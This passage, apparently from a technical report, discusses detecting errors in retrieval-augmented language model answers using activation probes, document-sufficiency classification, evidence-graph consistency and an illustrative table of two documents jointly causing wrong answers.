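Among these confident answers, the probes detected errors with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77. The best alternative for each model, either token probabilities or the model's own judgment of its answer, reached 0.55 to 0.62. A probe trained on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B still scored 0.63 in a pilot, so part of the signal comes from surface features of the text. Reviewing the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong caught 45% of Qwen's errors, compared with 37% when Qwen's own judgments determined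 which answers to review.

The probes show that an error is likely, but not why. A probe that read the activations before the model had written anything still scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers. It may have done so partly by recognizing difficult questions, which a model can get wrong for different reasons, such as bad arithmetic or using a figure from the wrong year. ReDeEP's scores for copying and recall don't establish the cause either, because a signal can accompany an error without causing it.

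Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested whether a model's activations show, before it answers, if its documents are sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. For each of 2,391 questions, they built three sets of five documents: one with the answer, one without it and one with two conflicting answers. They replaced real names with invented ones so that the models could not rely on memory. Probes on the activations of 16 models identified the right category in 69% to 91% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. The probes wrongly classed 6% to 14% of the insufficient or conflicting sets as answerable.

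Most of the models did little better than chance when instructed to decline or report a conflict. Their activations therefore contained information that their replies did not reflect. To test whether this information affected the output, Huq and colleagues copied activations from one case into another. This changed the probe's later classifications and often the generated text. These changes are causal evidence that the chosen layer matters. But copying a whole activation also moves other information, so the test doesn't show that a judgment about sufficiency controls the answer.

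### Do these signals work for other models?

Wang's probe design worked on all three models, but each model needed its own trained probe. When a probe trained on one financial dataset was tested on the other, its AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the signals that take less compute. Huq and colleagues found that probes could be swapped among three further-trained versions of the small model OLMo-2, but not between those versions and the original pretrained model.

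Four of the probes also classified answers in RAGTruth with 84% to 92% accuracy without further training. But their macro-F1, which gives the common and the rare category equal weight, was only 0.63 to 0.65, so they probably handled the rarer category poorly. RAGTruth has no labels for conflicting evidence, so this test covered only two of the three categories. Adding documents to the context can also make a probe less accurate. The accuracy of one trained on Llama-3.2-3B with five documents fell from 84% to 68% when the context held 20.

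Signals taken from the text itself can also fail to transfer between models. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) built a graph for each answer, linking its sentences to passages with similar embeddings. Hallucinated answers were expected to have fewer links. On average they did for three Llama-2 models, but for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B they scored higher than sound answers. Across all six models, the AUC was 0.556, where 0.5 is chance.

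The reversal is uncertain. GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.4% of its answers overall, which implies only about six hallucinated answers among the 146 in the test set. The full split also appeared at just one of five similarity thresholds, and at the two strictest, all six models followed the expected pattern. But the weak overall result is still a good reason to retest any detector on the model a company uses.

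### When two causes act together

The tests are easiest to interpret when an error has one cause. Suppose the context contains both the 2025 policy and a long booking guide, and the company asks the hotel question 20 times under each of four conditions. The results below are invented.

| 2025 policy | Booking guide | Wrong answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 12 |
| removed | present | 1 |
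| present | removed | 2 |
| removed | removed | 0 |

Removing the policy prevents 11 of the 12 errors, and removing the guide prevents 10. The errors can't be divided between the two documents because most occur only when both are present. The old policy supplies the wrong figure, and the guide may make the model less likely to give the right one. Testing all four combinations shows that both documents contribute, whereas removing only the policy would suggest that it was the whole cause.

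Duplicate evidence can hide the cause of a wrong answer. If the 2025 policy and a manager's email both give the old limit of 160 euros, removing only one leaves that figure in the context, and the model may keep giving it. Neither document then looks responsible until the company removes both.
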